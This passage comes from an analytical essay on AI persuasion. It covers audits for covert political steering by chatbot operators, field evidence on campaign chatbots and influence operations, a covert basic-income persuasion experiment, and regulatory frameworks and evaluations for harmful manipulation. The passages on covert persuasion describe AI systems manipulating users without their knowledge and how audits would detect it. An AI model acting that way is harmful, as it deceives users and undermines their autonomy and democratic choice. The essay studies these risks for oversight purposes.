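The opposite error, mistaking independent opinions for a coordinated campaign, is at least as worrying. If 500 residents each ask a chatbot to help them write to the Senate, their letters will probably make much the same case. The letters would look coordinated, and officials might dismiss sincere opinions as fake. Shared arguments are therefore weak evidence of coordination without other signs of it, such as how the accounts behave.

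Outside audits avoid this problem when the suspected manipulator is the company that runs the chatbot. Auditors can send the same prompts repeatedly and check whether the answers become more political, as Velez and colleagues suggest. They would compare the chatbot with its earlier behaviour, so it wouldn't matter whether its arguments were common or new. A covert campaign on a single issue would be harder to spot this way than a general shift to the left or right, because it would change fewer answers.

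### Persuasion outside experiments

None of these methods works on people who don't listen. Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them, and cites estimates by Chen and colleagues that reflect this. When the cost of reaching people is included, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and about $100 with traditional campaign methods. The saving is modest considering how little the text costs to produce.

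Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for large real-world effects of AI persuasion and finds none. Campaigns in the 2026 midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 percent of it by Republicans. If the advertisements had worked, Republicans might have beaten their polls, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points. None of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on such operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of impact, and several wrote replies to their own posts because they received none from other people.

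The election result is weak evidence by itself. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and an effect of advertising could be too small to detect given a four-point error. Using AI to produce an advertisement is also different from having a model argue with a voter. The influence operations date from 2024, when models were much weaker.

Tadepalli's figures for campaign chatbots are more informative, since these do hold conversations. In one campaign, 1.7 percent of the voters it texted replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, or 17 to 34 of every 10,000 voters texted. Even if the chatbot moved this group by 21 points, as the open conversation about basic income did, the campaign would gain only about four to seven votes.

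A company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience, but it has to wait for the subject to come up. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for one week of September 2026, when elections or voting came up in about 0.51 percent of US conversations with Claude and people asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01 percent. In their own experiment, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, although they had chosen a topic with many openings and later added features to create more. Participants who had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as others were no more persuaded.

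People in the covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were small, at 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations, but a company that tried harder to persuade users would probably lose more goodwill.

Linch takes a middle position, placing current AI between the median person and the median professional when persuasion includes skills such as building relationships and capturing attention. The ChangeMyView experiment suggests that willingness to listen matters. A model from 2024 did very well there, but the forum's users ask strangers to challenge their opinions, so the accounts already had their attention. Chatbots may likewise already have the attention of people who ask them for advice on a decision or come to rely on them as companions.

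The basic income experiment is the strongest evidence on ordinary use, and it points to small effects. It used a model with restrained instructions and no special training to persuade, so it doesn't show how large the effects could be. Velez and colleagues note that even an effect of this size could matter in a close election.

### Rules on harmful manipulation

The European Commission's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. It defines the risk as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, with particular emphasis on long exchanges and influence that people can't easily detect. This covers volume, invented evidence and selective facts fairly well, but doesn't single out new arguments.

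In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangerous capabilities that its Preparedness Framework tracks, and said it would handle the problem by restricting the use of its models for political campaigning and investigating misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework that September, with a threshold for models that could systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

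The tests in use don't measure whether an argument is new. OpenAI's ChangeMyView test asked raters how good an argument was compared with human ones. The Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, which Costello and colleagues used to check compliance, measures whether a model tries to persuade someone of a harmful claim. Costello and colleagues' question about information people had not heard before comes closest, but it covers a whole conversation and doesn't separate new arguments from invented facts. A more useful test would show listeners each argument separately and ask whether they had heard it before and how they would answer it.
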